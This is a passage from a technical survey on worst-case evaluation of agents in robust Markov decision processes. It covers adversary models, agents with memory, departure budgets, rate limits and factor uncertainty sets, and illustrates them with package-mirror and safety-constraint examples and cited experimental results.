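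A single budget also couples errors differently from a shared parameter. It limits their combined size but not their direction, so it can't express the fact that a package missing from mirror A must be on mirror B. Kumar and colleagues note that their method extends to a set made up of several balls, and that enough small balls can approximate any set. They add that the number required may be prohibitively large, so this approximation doesn't avoid the hardness of the general problem.

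## Testing agents that remember earlier steps

The calculations so far have mostly been for memoryless agents, which behave the same way whenever they return to a state. Many agents instead act on what happened earlier in the run. A download script may give up on a mirror that has just failed, and a language-model agent usually has a record of everything it has done so far. An adversary gains nothing by changing the environment during the run if the agent is memoryless and the set is rectangular, but it can gain a great deal if the agent has memory. Such an agent may use its first few steps to work out which environment it is in, and only an adversary that can still change the environment can use that knowledge to make the agent do worse.

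### A learner and a coin-tosser

Suppose the coding agent from the package task has to fetch ten packages, one per round, with one attempt at each. Each package is on exactly one of the two mirrors. One version of the agent, the learner, tosses a coin to choose a mirror in the first round, then always tries the mirror that had the previous package. It can identify that mirror even after a failed attempt, because a package missing from one mirror is on the other. A second version tosses a coin in every round.

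If the same mirror has all ten packages, the learner gets the first with probability 0.5 and the other nine for certain, so it averages 9.5 successes. If the adversary instead chooses a mirror for each package before the agent acts, and switches mirrors after every package, the learner fails in every round after the first and averages 0.5 successes. The coin-tosser averages 5 in both cases, so which agent looks better depends on the adversary.

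Checking for rectangularity doesn't reveal the problem here. Only the state "ready" has uncertain transitions, so no two states share an unknown, which makes the set rectangular.

A timetable that alternates between the mirrors, written before the run starts, can hold the learner to 0.5 expected successes, so the adversary doesn't need to watch the agent either. An operator who rotates packages for maintenance could produce such a timetable by accident. An agent that picks a mirror after the first round and never reconsiders is even easier to defeat. Its expected total is also 9.5 successes if nothing changes, but a single switch after that round makes it fail on all nine remaining packages. The same switch would make the learner that follows the last package fail in only one round.

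### When learning can improve the guarantee

Grand-Clément analyses an endless, discounted version of this task in which p, the probability that a package is on mirror A, is either 0 or 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best memoryless agent chooses a mirror by coin toss and guarantees a return of 2.37. If p stays fixed, an agent that uses the first result to choose a mirror for the rest of the run guarantees 4.29, only 0.45 less than the 4.74 it would earn if it knew the right mirror from the start.

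If p can change at every request, no agent can guarantee more than 2.37. The adversary knows the agent's policy and the run so far, so it can work out which mirror the agent is less likely to try next and put the package there. The agent's chance of success is therefore never above one half. The agent that settles on a mirror after the first result guarantees only 0.45 against this adversary.

Grand-Clément proves a general version of this result for adversaries that choose at every step after seeing the current state, whether or not they see the action. For any closed and bounded uncertainty set, some memoryless agent achieves the best possible guarantee. A learning agent can therefore never score higher than the best memoryless agent on a per-step test, so an evaluator who selects agents by that score has no reason to pick one that learns.

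Memory can help a little if the adversary must choose a complete model before it sees the state. In a four-state example with two possible models, Grand-Clément finds that an agent that changes its probabilities after the first step can guarantee 0.3125, compared with 0.30 for the best memoryless agent. In this example, the agent only needs to remember how many steps have passed, not what happened in them.

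Learning may not improve the guarantee against a fixed model either. Suppose p stays fixed but can take any value from 0 to 1, and each package lands on a mirror independently of the others. The learner's expected number of successes in ten rounds is then

0.5 + 9(p² + (1 − p)²)

This is 9.5 at p = 0 and p = 1, but only 5 at p = 0.5, where earlier packages carry no information about the next one. No agent can do better than 5 at p = 0.5, so the coin-tosser already has the best guarantee. Grand-Clément shows that some memoryless agent achieves the best guarantee against a fixed model whenever the set of models is closed, bounded, s-rectangular and convex. The theorem doesn't cover the example with a guarantee of 4.29, because a set of only two models isn't convex.

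Grand-Clément and colleagues derive the existence of an optimal memoryless agent from a property called strong duality, which concerns the order of moves. If the adversary had to announce its model before the agent chose a policy, the lowest return the adversary could force would be an upper limit on what any agent can guarantee, with or without memory. When p can only be 0 or 1, this limit is 4.74, well above the coin-tosser's 2.37, so an agent that learns might do better. If p = 0.5 is also possible, the limit drops to 2.37, and no agent can guarantee more than the coin-tosser. An evaluator can calculate the gap between the limit and the best memoryless agent's return before testing any learning agents, to see whether memory could help.

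The theorem is about the best guarantee, however, and an evaluator has a particular agent to test. The learner's figure still depends on the adversary when the set is convex:

| Possible values of p | Learner, p fixed | Learner, p may change each round | Coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 7.88 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Anything from 0.1 to 0.9 | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

The last two rows also show a mistake that evaluators used to memoryless agents could make. Adding every average of the possible models to a rectangular set does not change a memoryless agent's worst case, so software can do it freely. For the learner, however, adding the values between 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the fixed-model figure from 7.88 to 5. An evaluator who simulates only the two extreme values when p could be 0.5 will therefore report 7.88, which is unsound because it is too high.

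### Agents that keep track of a safety limit

An agent can also use memory to track its own progress, without learning anything about the environment. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, study agents that maximise total reward while keeping a second total, which they call utility, above a required level. Utility can stand for a safety score. Both totals are worst-case expected values over a run of fixed length.

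One of their examples shows why such an agent needs memory. The process first moves to one of two states. One gives a reward of 1, and the other gives a safety score of 1. Both states lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses between one more unit of reward and one more unit of safety. The required safety score is 1. An agent that remembers its path can choose whichever unit it is missing, so it finishes with exactly 1 of each on every path, and therefore against every adversary.

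A memoryless agent has to choose safety often enough to meet the safety requirement even when the path rarely provides it. If the probability of passing through the rewarding state can be anything from 1 − p̄ to p̄, a memoryless agent that meets the requirement can guarantee a reward of at most 2(1 − p̄), which is 0.2 for p̄ = 0.9. Memory raises this guarantee even against a changing adversary, which it could not do in the package task. The theorem about memoryless agents applies to a single return, but this task has two totals, reward and safety.

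In another example, the same agent meets the limit against a fixed adversary and breaks it against a changing one. The required safety score is now ½:

1. The agent tosses a coin to choose between a left and a right route. The right route adds ½ to the safety score and the left route adds nothing.
2. Both routes lead to the same middle state. From there the process moves to state X with probability p and to state Y with probability 1 − p, where p is again between 1 − p̄ and p̄.
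3. In X or Y, the agent can add either ½ to the safety score or 1 to the reward. If it came by the left route, it chooses safety in X and reward in Y. If it came by the right route, it does the opposite.

The expected safety score is p/2 after the left route and ½ + (1 − p)/2 after the right. If p is the same on both routes, it cancels out of the average, and the agent scores exactly ½ for every p. An adversary that knows the route can set p = 1 − p̄ after the left and p = p̄ after the right, which lowers the score to

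½ − (p̄ − ½)/2

For p̄ = 0.9, the agent scores 0.30, well short of the required ½. Ganguly and Ghosh use a much smaller set in their main experiments. It contains every distribution within 0.05 of the nominal one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With that set, p in this example would range from about 0.34 to 0.66, and the agent would score 0.42.

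The agent can break the limit only if p depends on the route taken to the middle state. p doesn't have to change during a run, because the process reaches that state only once per run. A timetable like the one that defeats the learner wouldn't make the agent break the limit, because both routes take the same number of steps and so would get the same p. The evaluator therefore needs to ask whether the agent's route can affect what happens in the middle state. It could, for example, if the right route used up part of a request quota that the middle state also draws on.

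An agent that meets the limit against the changing adversary also meets it against a fixed one. Failing against the changing adversary is weaker evidence, because the agent in this example fails there but would meet the limit in every environment with a single p.

Ganguly and Ghosh also trained an agent that tracks its remaining safety budget and compared it with four methods that use only the current state. On a six-state river-crossing task with a cost limit of 4.5, the budget-tracking agent's average cost was 4.41, while the others' ranged from 6.00 to 11.55. On a second task with a limit of 15, its average cost was 14.96, while the others' ranged from 19.85 to 24.12. These results probably exaggerate how often memory matters, because the limits were deliberately set too strict for the other methods to find an acceptable policy. All the methods stayed within looser limits. The tests also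 used random disturbances and averaged the results over 100 runs, so they don't measure the worst case against either kind of adversary.

### Adding memory to the state

An evaluator can treat an agent with memory as memoryless by adding what the agent remembers to the state. For the learner in the package task, "ready" becomes three states: ready with no history, ready after a package on A, and ready after a package on B. The learner now follows a fixed rule in each state, so the robust Bellman equations apply to it. Ganguly and Ghosh similarly add the remaining budget to the state. This budget starts at the required safety score and falls by whatever the agent collects.

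The larger process also needs an uncertainty set. Ganguly and Ghosh let the adversary choose transitions separately for every combination of step, state, budget and action, from the region the original set allowed for that step, state and action. The new set is rectangular by construction, so dynamic programming gives an exact worst case over it. But the adversary can now use one p in the middle state when the remaining budget is ½ and another when it is 0, which amounts to choosing p after seeing the route. Ganguly and Ghosh acknowledge this and define their problem with a changing adversary from the start.

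An evaluator can easily make the same choice by accident. Suppose an evaluator knows that one mirror has all the packages, and adds the last result to the state only because the software requires a memoryless agent. The software then has three "ready" states with uncertain transitions and minimises in each one separately. It puts the next package on B after a package on A, and on A after a package on B. The reported figure is 0.5 instead of 9.5, even though the evaluator never decided that packages could move. Adding the round number to the state has a similar effect, because it gives the adversary a separate choice for each round.

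Adding memory to the state turns one unknown into several copies. In the safety example, the copies are p_left and p_right. A fixed environment requires p_left = p_right, so the rectangular set becomes a coupled one. Treating the copies as independent ignores that coupling and replaces the per-trajectory adversary with a per-step one.

Independent copies are appropriate if the real transitions may depend on what the agent did earlier. If the only source of uncertainty is estimation error in a fixed environment, they are too pessimistic, because when an evaluator estimates p in the middle state from one log and uses that estimate for every budget, any error is the same for all of them.

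To keep the per-trajectory adversary, the evaluator has to require all copies of a state to use the same transitions, and then use the methods for coupled sets from the previous section. With a short list of models, it calculates the agent's return on the larger process under each one. In the package task, both models give 9.5. With a continuous range, the evaluator splits the range into pieces as before. If p in the safety example lies in a piece of width w, independent copies within that piece can lower the score by at most w/4. The lower bound is 0.30 for the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, 0.45 with four equal pieces and 0.475 with eight, approaching the true value of ½.

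The number of added states depends on how much the agent remembers. The learner needs only three versions of "ready", but an agent whose choices depend on its complete record could face 4⁹ = 262,144 histories by the tenth round, since each earlier round has two possible actions and two possible results. If safety scores can take any value, Ganguly and Ghosh round the remaining budget to a grid. The number of grid points needed is proportional to H²/ε, where H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the allowed error. The extra states barely increase the data required, because the same samples serve every budget, but the computation grows in proportion to the size of the grid.

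When the memory is too large to list, the evaluator can still simulate the agent in one fixed model at a time. Each simulation uses a single p, so all the copies stay equal however much the agent remembers. Estimating the per-step figure is much harder because the evaluator must also search for an adversary that responds to the agent's history. If that search misses the most damaging response, the reported figure will be too high.

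## Limiting how often, how fast or through what causes the environment can change

Many real environments change during a run, but not as freely as a per-step adversary could change them. A mirror may have an outage twice a week, or its stock may drift by a few per cent a day. An evaluator who knows such a limit can impose it on the adversary, usually by adding a state variable that determines what the adversary may still do. Knowing that a few shared causes drive all the changes, however, often makes no difference to the worst case.

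### A budget of departures

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, assume that the environment deviates from the nominal model only a limited number of times. When it deviates, the adversary may choose any transitions in the uncertainty set for the current state. In one version, they limit the number of steps with abnormal transitions, and the adversary decides during the run when to use them. In the other, they limit the number of states with abnormal transitions, and the adversary must choose those states before the run.

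Suppose a job goes to one of two servers with equal probability. Each server completes it with probability 0.5 normally and 0.1 during a departure, and the budget allows one departure. An adversary that decides during the run can wait to see which server gets the job, so the job succeeds with probability 0.1. An adversary that must choose a server in advance picks the wrong one half the time, so the job succeeds with probability 0.3.

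The version that counts steps is easy to compute. Let K be the budget, k the number of departures used so far and P̂ the nominal model. For an agent that always does the same thing in the same state, the worst-case values satisfy

v(s, k) = the smaller of
(a) Σ_s′ P̂(s, s′) [r(s, s′) + γv(s′, k)]
(b) min over P(s) in 𝒫(s) of Σ_s′ P(s, s′) [r(s, s′) + γv(s′, k + 1)]

when k is below K. Once k reaches K, only (a) remains. In (a) the adversary saves its budget, and in (b) it uses one departure. The evaluator first solves the equations for k = K, which give the ordinary nominal values, and then works back to k = 0. This takes about K + 1 times as much work as a calculation without a budget. If the agent randomises, the evaluator also averages over its actions, either before or after the adversary chooses, depending on whether the adversary sees the action.

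Suppose that p in the two-stage job is nominally 0.5, and that with each departure the adversary can set it anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 for one stage. With no departures, the job succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With one departure, the adversary can lower one of the two factors to 0.1, which reduces the probability to 0.05. With two, it can reduce the probability to 0.01, the same as an unrestricted per-step adversary.

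The web service from the section on dynamic programming has a return of 7.07 under the nominal model and 5.12 against an unrestricted adversary. With a budget of one departure from the nominal model, the return is 6.87, and with ten it is 5.80. In this example, a departure does the same damage in every state, and discounting makes early damage count most, so the adversary uses all ten departures in the first ten steps. After that, the service follows the nominal model, which may not be the scenario the evaluator wanted to test.

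For endless runs, Mannor and colleagues also consider a budget in which a departure at step t uses β^t, with β at most 1, so later departures use less. With β = 0.9, an adversary that departs at every step uses 10 in total. Half that budget gives a return of 6.09, halfway between the two extremes, and the timing of departures no longer matters because the damage and the amount of budget used shrink at the same rate. The remaining budget can now take many values, so the evaluator has to round it to a grid.

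A budget is also informative for agents with memory. The earlier learner fetches ten packages, tossing a coin for the first and then always trying the mirror that had the previous one. In the nominal model, all the packages are on mirror A, and each departure puts one of them on mirror B. An isolated departure can make the learner fail twice, once on the moved package and once on the next. With a budget of K departures, its worst-case expected number of successes is therefore 9.5 − 2K for K up to four, and 0.5 for five or more. The coin-tosser averages 5 whatever the budget, so the learner has the better guarantee only if at most two packages can be moved.

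### When the nominal model is wrong all the time

A budget of departures doesn't protect against a nominal model that is wrong at every step. Suppose the agent requests both packages from mirror A and each request succeeds with the same probability p, so the job succeeds with probability p². With a nominal p of 0.5, a budget of one gives a worst-case success probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If p is actually 0.1 for both requests, the job succeeds with probability 0.01, so the reported 0.05 is unsound. Covering the error in both requests would take a budget of two, and in a longer run a constant error would exceed any small budget.

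The evaluator can handle both problems with two uncertainty sets. At an ordinary step, the adversary chooses from a small set that covers estimation error, and at a departure it chooses from the full set. In the recursion, (a) becomes a minimum over the small set. If p is normally between 0.4 and 0.6 in the original two-stage job, budgets of zero, one and two departures give worst-case values of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01.

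The version that counts states suits cases where the model is badly wrong for a few states and stays wrong. One wrong state can do more harm than one abnormal step, because the agent may visit it many times. If the transitions out of "running" are at their worst throughout, the web service's return falls to 6.04, compared with 6.87 for a single abnormal step.

Limiting the number of wrong states makes computation much harder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) point out in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* that even evaluating a given agent is NP-hard under this limit. Small budgets are still manageable, because once the evaluator has picked the wrong states, the rest is an ordinary rectangular problem. There are 1,140 sets of wrong states to try with 20 states and a budget of three, but about 17 trillion with 100 states and a budget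 of ten.

Evaluation is easy if only the final rewards can depart. The evaluator multiplies the possible loss at each final state by the probability of reaching that state, then adds up the K largest products. Finding the best agent can still be hard. Mannor and colleagues show how to find the best randomising agent efficiently, but Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best agent that doesn't randomise is NP-hard, even with two steps and one departure. They also give an example in which an agent that tosses a coin guarantees 0.5, while no agent that doesn't randomise guarantees more than 0. Agents that never randomise may therefore be unable to reach a pass mark based on the best randomising agent.

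### Choosing the size of the budget

Mannor and colleagues derive a budget from the probability of a departure. If departures at different steps are independent and the expected number over the run is μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is no more than

μ + (c/3) (1 + √(1 + 18μ/c)), where c = ln(1/δ)

With 100 steps, a 5% chance of a departure at each and δ = 0.05, this gives a budget of 11 departures, while the exact binomial distribution gives 9. Up to 5% of runs may exceed the budget, and the worst-case value for the budget doesn't cover them. To get a sound figure for the expected return, the evaluator has to subtract from that value δ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. If each of the 100 steps earns between 0 and 1, the deduction is up to 5.

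The formula also depends heavily on steps being affected independently of one another. An outage that lasts an hour may affect every step in that hour, so the evaluator should count affected steps in the logs rather than incidents.

A budget is unnecessarily pessimistic, however, if departures are independent and their probability is known. Grand-Clément shows that when nature draws the transition probabilities afresh at every step, only their average at each step affects the expected return. Suppose each request in the two-stage job has a 10% chance of a departure. Each request then succeeds with probability at least 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the job succeeds with probability at least 0.21. A budget of one departure covers 99% of runs but gives a success probability of only 0.05, because the adversary always uses its departure. A budget makes more sense when the evaluator can bound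 the number of departures but has no reason to think their timing is random. Maintenance windows are an example, since they may well coincide with the agent's busiest hours.

Mannor and colleagues tested budgets in a simulated shop that normally averages ten customers a day but sometimes has a rush of twenty. Over 100 days, an ordering policy planned for roughly the expected number of rushes performed about as well as the best policy for the true rush probability. Policies planned for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse. Because the rushes were random, the test measures average performance and does not establish a guarantee.

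### Whether the agent can see the departures

To find the best agent, the recursion in Mannor and colleagues' paper also maximises over actions for every combination of state and number of departures used. It therefore assumes that the agent knows how much of the budget has been used. They think this is reasonable if a departure comes with a visible signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or produces an outcome that is very rare under the nominal model. Grand-Clément says the assumption differs significantly from the usual model, in which the agent sees only states and its own actions. For example, a single failed request doesn't reveal whether p was 0.5 or 0.1.

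This doesn't matter for evaluating a finished agent. The equations above take the agent's behaviour as given, and k only records what the adversary has done. An agent that ignores k needs no special treatment. If the agent reacts to departures, the evaluator lets the agent's actions depend on k.

Whether an agent can notice departures matters when setting a pass mark. Suppose an agent has two jobs and the budget allows one departure. The first job earns 1 normally and 0 during a departure. In the second, the agent can take a shortcut, which earns 1 normally and −1 during a departure, or a safe route, which always earns 0.6. An agent that notices departures can guarantee a total of 1 by taking the shortcut only if a departure has already happened. An agent that can't notice them does best by tossing a coin between the two routes, which guarantees a total of 0.8 on average. A pass mark of 1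 would therefore fail every agent that can't notice departures.

### k-rectangular sets

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016), in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, generalise the budget to other kinds of coupling. Their definition applies to runs of fixed length in which the agent visits each state at most once. Suppose the evaluator learns the transitions out of some states. The set of transitions still possible for a group of other states may depend on what the evaluator has learned. The uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group, there are at most k different such sets.

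In an s-rectangular set, learning about one state reveals nothing about the others, so k = 1. With a budget of K departures, only the number left matters, so k = K + 1. If p in the two-stage job can take five values, there are six possible answers for stage two. One is "any of the five values", which applies while stage one is unknown, and the other five are the individual values that stage one could reveal. If p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, there are infinitely many answers, so the set isn't k-rectangular for any k.

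The evaluator adds the current answer, x, to the state. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the worst case satisfies

v(s, x) = min over P(s) allowed by x of Σ_s′ P(s, s′) [r(s, s′) + v(s′, x′)]

where x′ is what remains possible after the adversary has chosen P(s). The number of states grows by a factor of at most k. With the five values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the adversary's choice at stage one fixes p for stage two, and the recursion gives 0.09, the per-trajectory figure.

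The two figures can differ because the adversary's choices must fit a single possible model along each path through the states, but it may use different models on different paths. This is why it could always make the chosen server depart in the job with two servers. The k-rectangular figure is therefore sound for a fixed model but may be conservative.

k can also be very large. If the uncertainty set is a union of ten rectangular sets, each observation may rule out some of them, and up to 1,023 different combinations can remain. Grand-Clément adds that it is unclear how to extend the definition to endless runs, where the agent returns to the same states. As with budgets, the search for the best agent assumes that the agent sees the transition probabilities the adversary has chosen.

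### A limit on the speed of change

A budget treats any change as a departure, however small. Mannor and colleagues have a version in which a partial departure uses only part of a unit, but some environments are never quite at their nominal values and simply move slowly. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the environment by a vector of parameters ψ and require that

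‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L

at every step t. One of their examples is a pendulum with uncertain mass and rod length. An unrestricted per-step adversary could replace the rod with a much longer one between two swings, whereas a rate limit allows only gradual changes such as wear.

What the adversary can do next depends on the current parameters, so the evaluator adds them to the state. If ψ is the value at the previous step, the worst-case value for an agent with policy π satisfies

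v(s, ψ) = min over ψ′ within L of ψ of Σₐ π(s, a) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_ψ′(s, a, s′) v(s′, ψ′)]

where ψ′ must also lie in the range considered possible. Zouitine and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges, for the same reason as the ordinary robust Bellman equations. If the starting parameters are unknown, the evaluator reports the minimum over all of them.

In the two-stage job, the adversary's best strategy is to start at p = 0.1 and raise p by L before the second request. The success probability is then 0.1 × (0.9 − L). The table compares this with the earlier budgets.

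| Limit on the adversary | p at stage one | p at stage two | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No departures from p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One departure | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Two departures | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| L = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| L = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| L = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| L = 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

A budget of zero holds the adversary to the nominal model, but a rate limit of zero still lets it choose any fixed p, as the per-trajectory adversary does. Loosening either limit far enough gives the unrestricted per-step figure. Knowing the starting value also raises the worst-case success probability. If p is 0.5 at the first request and L is 0.2, that probability is at least 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, compared with 0.07 when the start is unknown.

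L is a limit per step, so it depends on how quickly the agent works. Suppose logs show that p never moves by more than 0.2 in a day. If the two requests are an hour apart, L is about 0.008 and the figure is 0.089, almost the same as for a fixed p. If they are a week apart, p has time to cross its whole range, and the figure is 0.01. The logs must also be detailed enough to show fast changes, since daily averages would hide hourly swings.

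Small changes can do a lot of harm if the adversary times them well. In the example with two servers and a router, the return is 4.99 if the router keeps the same x and 0 if it can change x freely. With a rate limit of L, the adversary can set x to 0.5 − L/2 when the agent is on server 0 and to 0.5 + L/2 when it is on server 1. The agent then stays on its server with probability 0.5 − L/2 at every request, and the return is 5 − 5L. A limit of 0.2 therefore lets the adversary reduce the return to 4 or perhaps lower.

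A rate limit makes no difference if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the agent is memoryless. As earlier sections explained, the worst adversary then never changes its choice, so it satisfies any rate limit. Suppose different companies run the two mirrors, and each stage has its own success probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The adversary keeps both at 0.1, so the worst-case success probability is 0.01 even for L = 0. A rate limit can raise the worst case only if several states share a parameter or the agent has memory.

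As with budgets, hiding ψ from the agent makes it harder to find the best agent but not to evaluate a memoryless one. Zouitine and colleagues note that there may then be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and their method for finding one may not converge. The equation above still has a unique solution for a fixed agent that ignores ψ.

The main drawback is that the number of states grows quickly. With a spacing of 0.05, one parameter between 0.1 and 0.9 needs 17 grid points for each original state, and three such parameters need 4,913. For simulated robots with three uncertain parameters, Zouitine and colleagues trained neural networks to play the agent and the adversary instead of using a grid. An evaluator who uses a grid shouldn't restrict the adversary to the grid points, because that can make the figure too high. It is safer to divide the range into cells, let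 the adversary use any value in the current cell, and let it move to any cell it could reach from somewhere in the current one.

A rate limit is unsound if the environment can jump. When an operator moves half the packages overnight or a server fails over to its backup, p may change by 0.5 in one step, even if it otherwise drifts by only 0.01 per step. The evaluator can combine the two limits so that p normally moves by at most L per step but may jump anywhere up to K times. The state must then include the current parameters and the number of jumps used.

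Zouitine and colleagues also bound how quickly a worst-case figure can become outdated. If rewards are fixed and lie between 0 and 1, and each transition distribution changes by at most L_P in L1 distance per step, the figure changes by at most γL_P/(1 − γ)² per step. With γ = 0.9 and L_P = 0.001, the bound is 0.09, compared with a highest possible return of 10.

### A few shared causes

A single network fault can affect a service in many different states. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model such shared causes with r factors, w₁ to w_r, each of which is a probability distribution over next states. The transitions for every state and action are a weighted average of these factors:

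P(s, a) = Σᵢ u(s, a, i) wᵢ, with wᵢ in 𝒲ᵢ

The weights u are known and add up to 1 for each state and action. The adversary chooses the factors, each from its own set 𝒲ᵢ and independently of the others. An uncertainty set of this form is r-rectangular. At each step, the environment in effect draws a factor according to the weights and then draws the next state from that factor.

The factors link the states, because changing one factor changes the transitions wherever it has a positive weight. Goyal and Grand-Clement describe the model as "significantly less conservative than prior approaches". They also give an efficient algorithm for finding the best agent, so weakening the adversary this way seems to require little extra computation.

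Later work showed that the adversary is often no weaker. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that if rewards don't depend on the next state, an r-rectangular set gives every memoryless agent the same worst-case value as its sa-rectangular extension. As in the version of the router example where rewards didn't depend on the next state, each next state is worth the same wherever the agent comes from, so the wᵢ with the lowest expected value is the worst for the agent at every state and action that uses factor i.

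Suppose a service is "up" or "down" and earns 1 for every step that begins with it up. At each step, a service that is up stays up with probability 0.9, and one that is down stays down with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the state of the network determines the next state, which is "up" with probability q, where q is between 0.2 and 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and a service that starts up, the return is 8.78 for q = 0.5 and 7.25 for q = 0.2. An adversary that could choose a separate q for each state would choose 0.2 in both, so the return would also be 7.25.

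Now suppose that every restart, meaning a move from "down" to "up", carries a penalty of 8. The reward then depends on the next state, and the worst q differs between the two states. The adversary still wants a low q when the service is up, to bring it down, but wants a high q when it is down, because the restart penalty exceeds what the service will earn from being up again. Requiring both states to share one q now raises the worst-case return from 4.32 to 5.05, but the evaluator can't rely on dynamic programming to find the higher figure. Evaluation is NP-hard in general for such rewards, even with a single factor, because the clique reduction described earlier uses only one shared distribution.

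Rewriting the reward doesn't avoid the difficulty. The evaluator could add a state "just restarted" and subtract the 8 on leaving it, so that no reward depends on the next state. But the network would lead from "down" to "just restarted" and from "up" to "up". Because these two distributions share the same q, the model needs two factors that the adversary can't choose independently, so it is no longer r-rectangular.

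The two-stage job is outside the model for the same reason. The chance of success is p at stage one and 1 − p at stage two, so no single distribution describes both. Even if the evaluator gives the reward on leaving a final "done" state, the worst case for a fixed p is higher than the worst case over the extension. The theorem rules out this gap for r-rectangular sets. Goyal and Grand-Clement show that a factor model can represent any uncertainty set if the factors may depend on one another, but evaluation is then as hard as for coupled sets in general.

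Where the equivalence holds, an adversary that fixes the factors before the run does as much harm to a memoryless agent as a per-step adversary that sees the state and the action. The evaluator therefore doesn't need evidence that the states share their causes or that the factors stay constant. The evaluator still needs evidence for the weights, because they determine how much the transitions in each state can change.

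Factors can still reduce the computation. Grand-Clément shows how to treat each of the r factors as an extra state between the agent's action and the next ordinary state. The new process has only r more states and is sa-rectangular, since the adversary acts only in the factor states. With 80 state-action pairs and five factors, each round takes five minimisations instead of 80.

Factors can also raise the worst-case figure by letting the evaluator pool data. Suppose each of the 80 pairs follows one of five factors, with 16 pairs to each, and the log has 1,000 observations of every pair. With 20 possible next states, estimating each pair separately gives an L1 radius of 0.21. If the evaluator knows which pairs share a factor and pools their data, each factor has 16,000 observations and a radius of 0.05. The worst-case figure rises entirely because the region is smaller, and it is sound only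 if the pooled pairs behave alike.

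## What experiments show about the cost of a stronger adversary

A stronger adversary can lower the worst-case figure for a finished agent, and training an agent against that adversary can lower the agent's return in ordinary conditions. Papers tend to call both effects conservatism. An evaluator with a finished agent needs to know how much the worst-case figure drops, but the experiments that come closest to measuring this also vary things other than the adversary's strength.

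### Factor sets against rectangular sets

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested factor models, in which shared distributions drive many transitions, on two problems small enough for exact calculation. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine with eight levels of wear and two repair states. In the other, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient who has five possible states of health and may die. The researchers scaled the nominal return of the best agent for the nominal model to 100, then computed that agent's worst-case return over a factor set and an s-rectangular set. In both sets, no single probability can change by more than τ.

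| Problem | Uncertainty set | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Factor | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
| Machine | s-rectangular | 91.74 | 88.56 | 85.46 |
| Patient | Factor | 50.26 | 41.74 | 35.63 |
| Patient | s-rectangular | 45.75 | 37.37 | 31.51 |

The s-rectangular figures are 2.7 to 4.6 points lower, and Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that factor sets are less conservative. But the links between states can't explain the difference. Rewards in both problems depend only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that, for such rewards, a factor set has the same worst case as its sa-rectangular extension, which has no links.

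However, the sets differ in size. In the machine problem, each factor can change by a total of √10 × τ (3.16τ), so the transitions for any one action can't change by more than that. In the s-rectangular set, the two actions in each state share a total of √20 × τ (4.47τ). The nominal agent always takes the same action in a given state, so the adversary can apply the whole change to that action. This limit is 1.41 times as large as in the factor set, and the agent's loss is about 1.47 times as large.

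In the patient problem, the budget is 1.73 times as large, but the loss is only 1.06 to 1.09 times as large. The cap on single probabilities probably explains this. Neither adversary can add more than τ to the chance of death at any step, and no other change it could make is nearly as harmful. Both results therefore measure the effect of a larger budget, not how much an evaluator gains by linking the states.

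An evaluator can't tell which of the two adversaries is stronger without knowing the agent. In the patient problem with τ = 0.09, the best possible agent guarantees 38.69 over the s-rectangular set but only 36.56 over the factor set, whereas the nominal agent guarantees less over the s-rectangular set. The order probably reverses because an agent that randomises over doses forces the s-rectangular adversary to divide its budget among them, while the factor set has no such shared limit.

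The same experiments measure how much nominal return an agent loses when it is optimised against each adversary. In the patient problem with τ = 0.09, the best agent for the factor set gives up 7.08 points of nominal return and raises its guarantee over that set by 0.93, compared with the nominal agent. The best agent for the s-rectangular set gives up more, 10.44 points, but raises its guarantee over that set by 7.18, a much larger gain per point lost. In the machine problem, the nominal agent is already the best for the factor set, so no nominal return is lost. The best agent for the s-rectangular set gives up 2.19 points and raises its guarantee by only 1.16.

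Goyal and Grand-Clement also ran the optimised agents on 10,000 randomly drawn models. The agents optimised for the factor set had higher averages throughout, for example 73.77 against 64.94 in the patient problem when all the probabilities varied independently by up to 0.09. These averages are a reasonable measure of ordinary performance but a poor guide to the worst case. At τ = 0.05, the agent with a worst case of 50.26 over the factor set averaged 82.08 when the probabilities varied independently and 98.66 when the random changes had a factor structure. An evaluator who had tested it only on random models would have concluded that errors in the model barely affected it.

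### Two searches over the same set

When an evaluator has to search a coupled set for a damaging model, the quality of the search affects the reported figure. Li and colleagues tested this by running their noisy and deterministic searches on the same sets.

The agent moves at random over a 5 × 5 grid. Each step carries a penalty of 10 in one corner, 0 in the opposite corner and 0.2 anywhere else, with a discount factor of 0.9. The results measure these penalties, so the adversary tries to maximize them. When the uncertainty set was sa-rectangular, the result of the deterministic search agreed with the average of 20 noisy searches.

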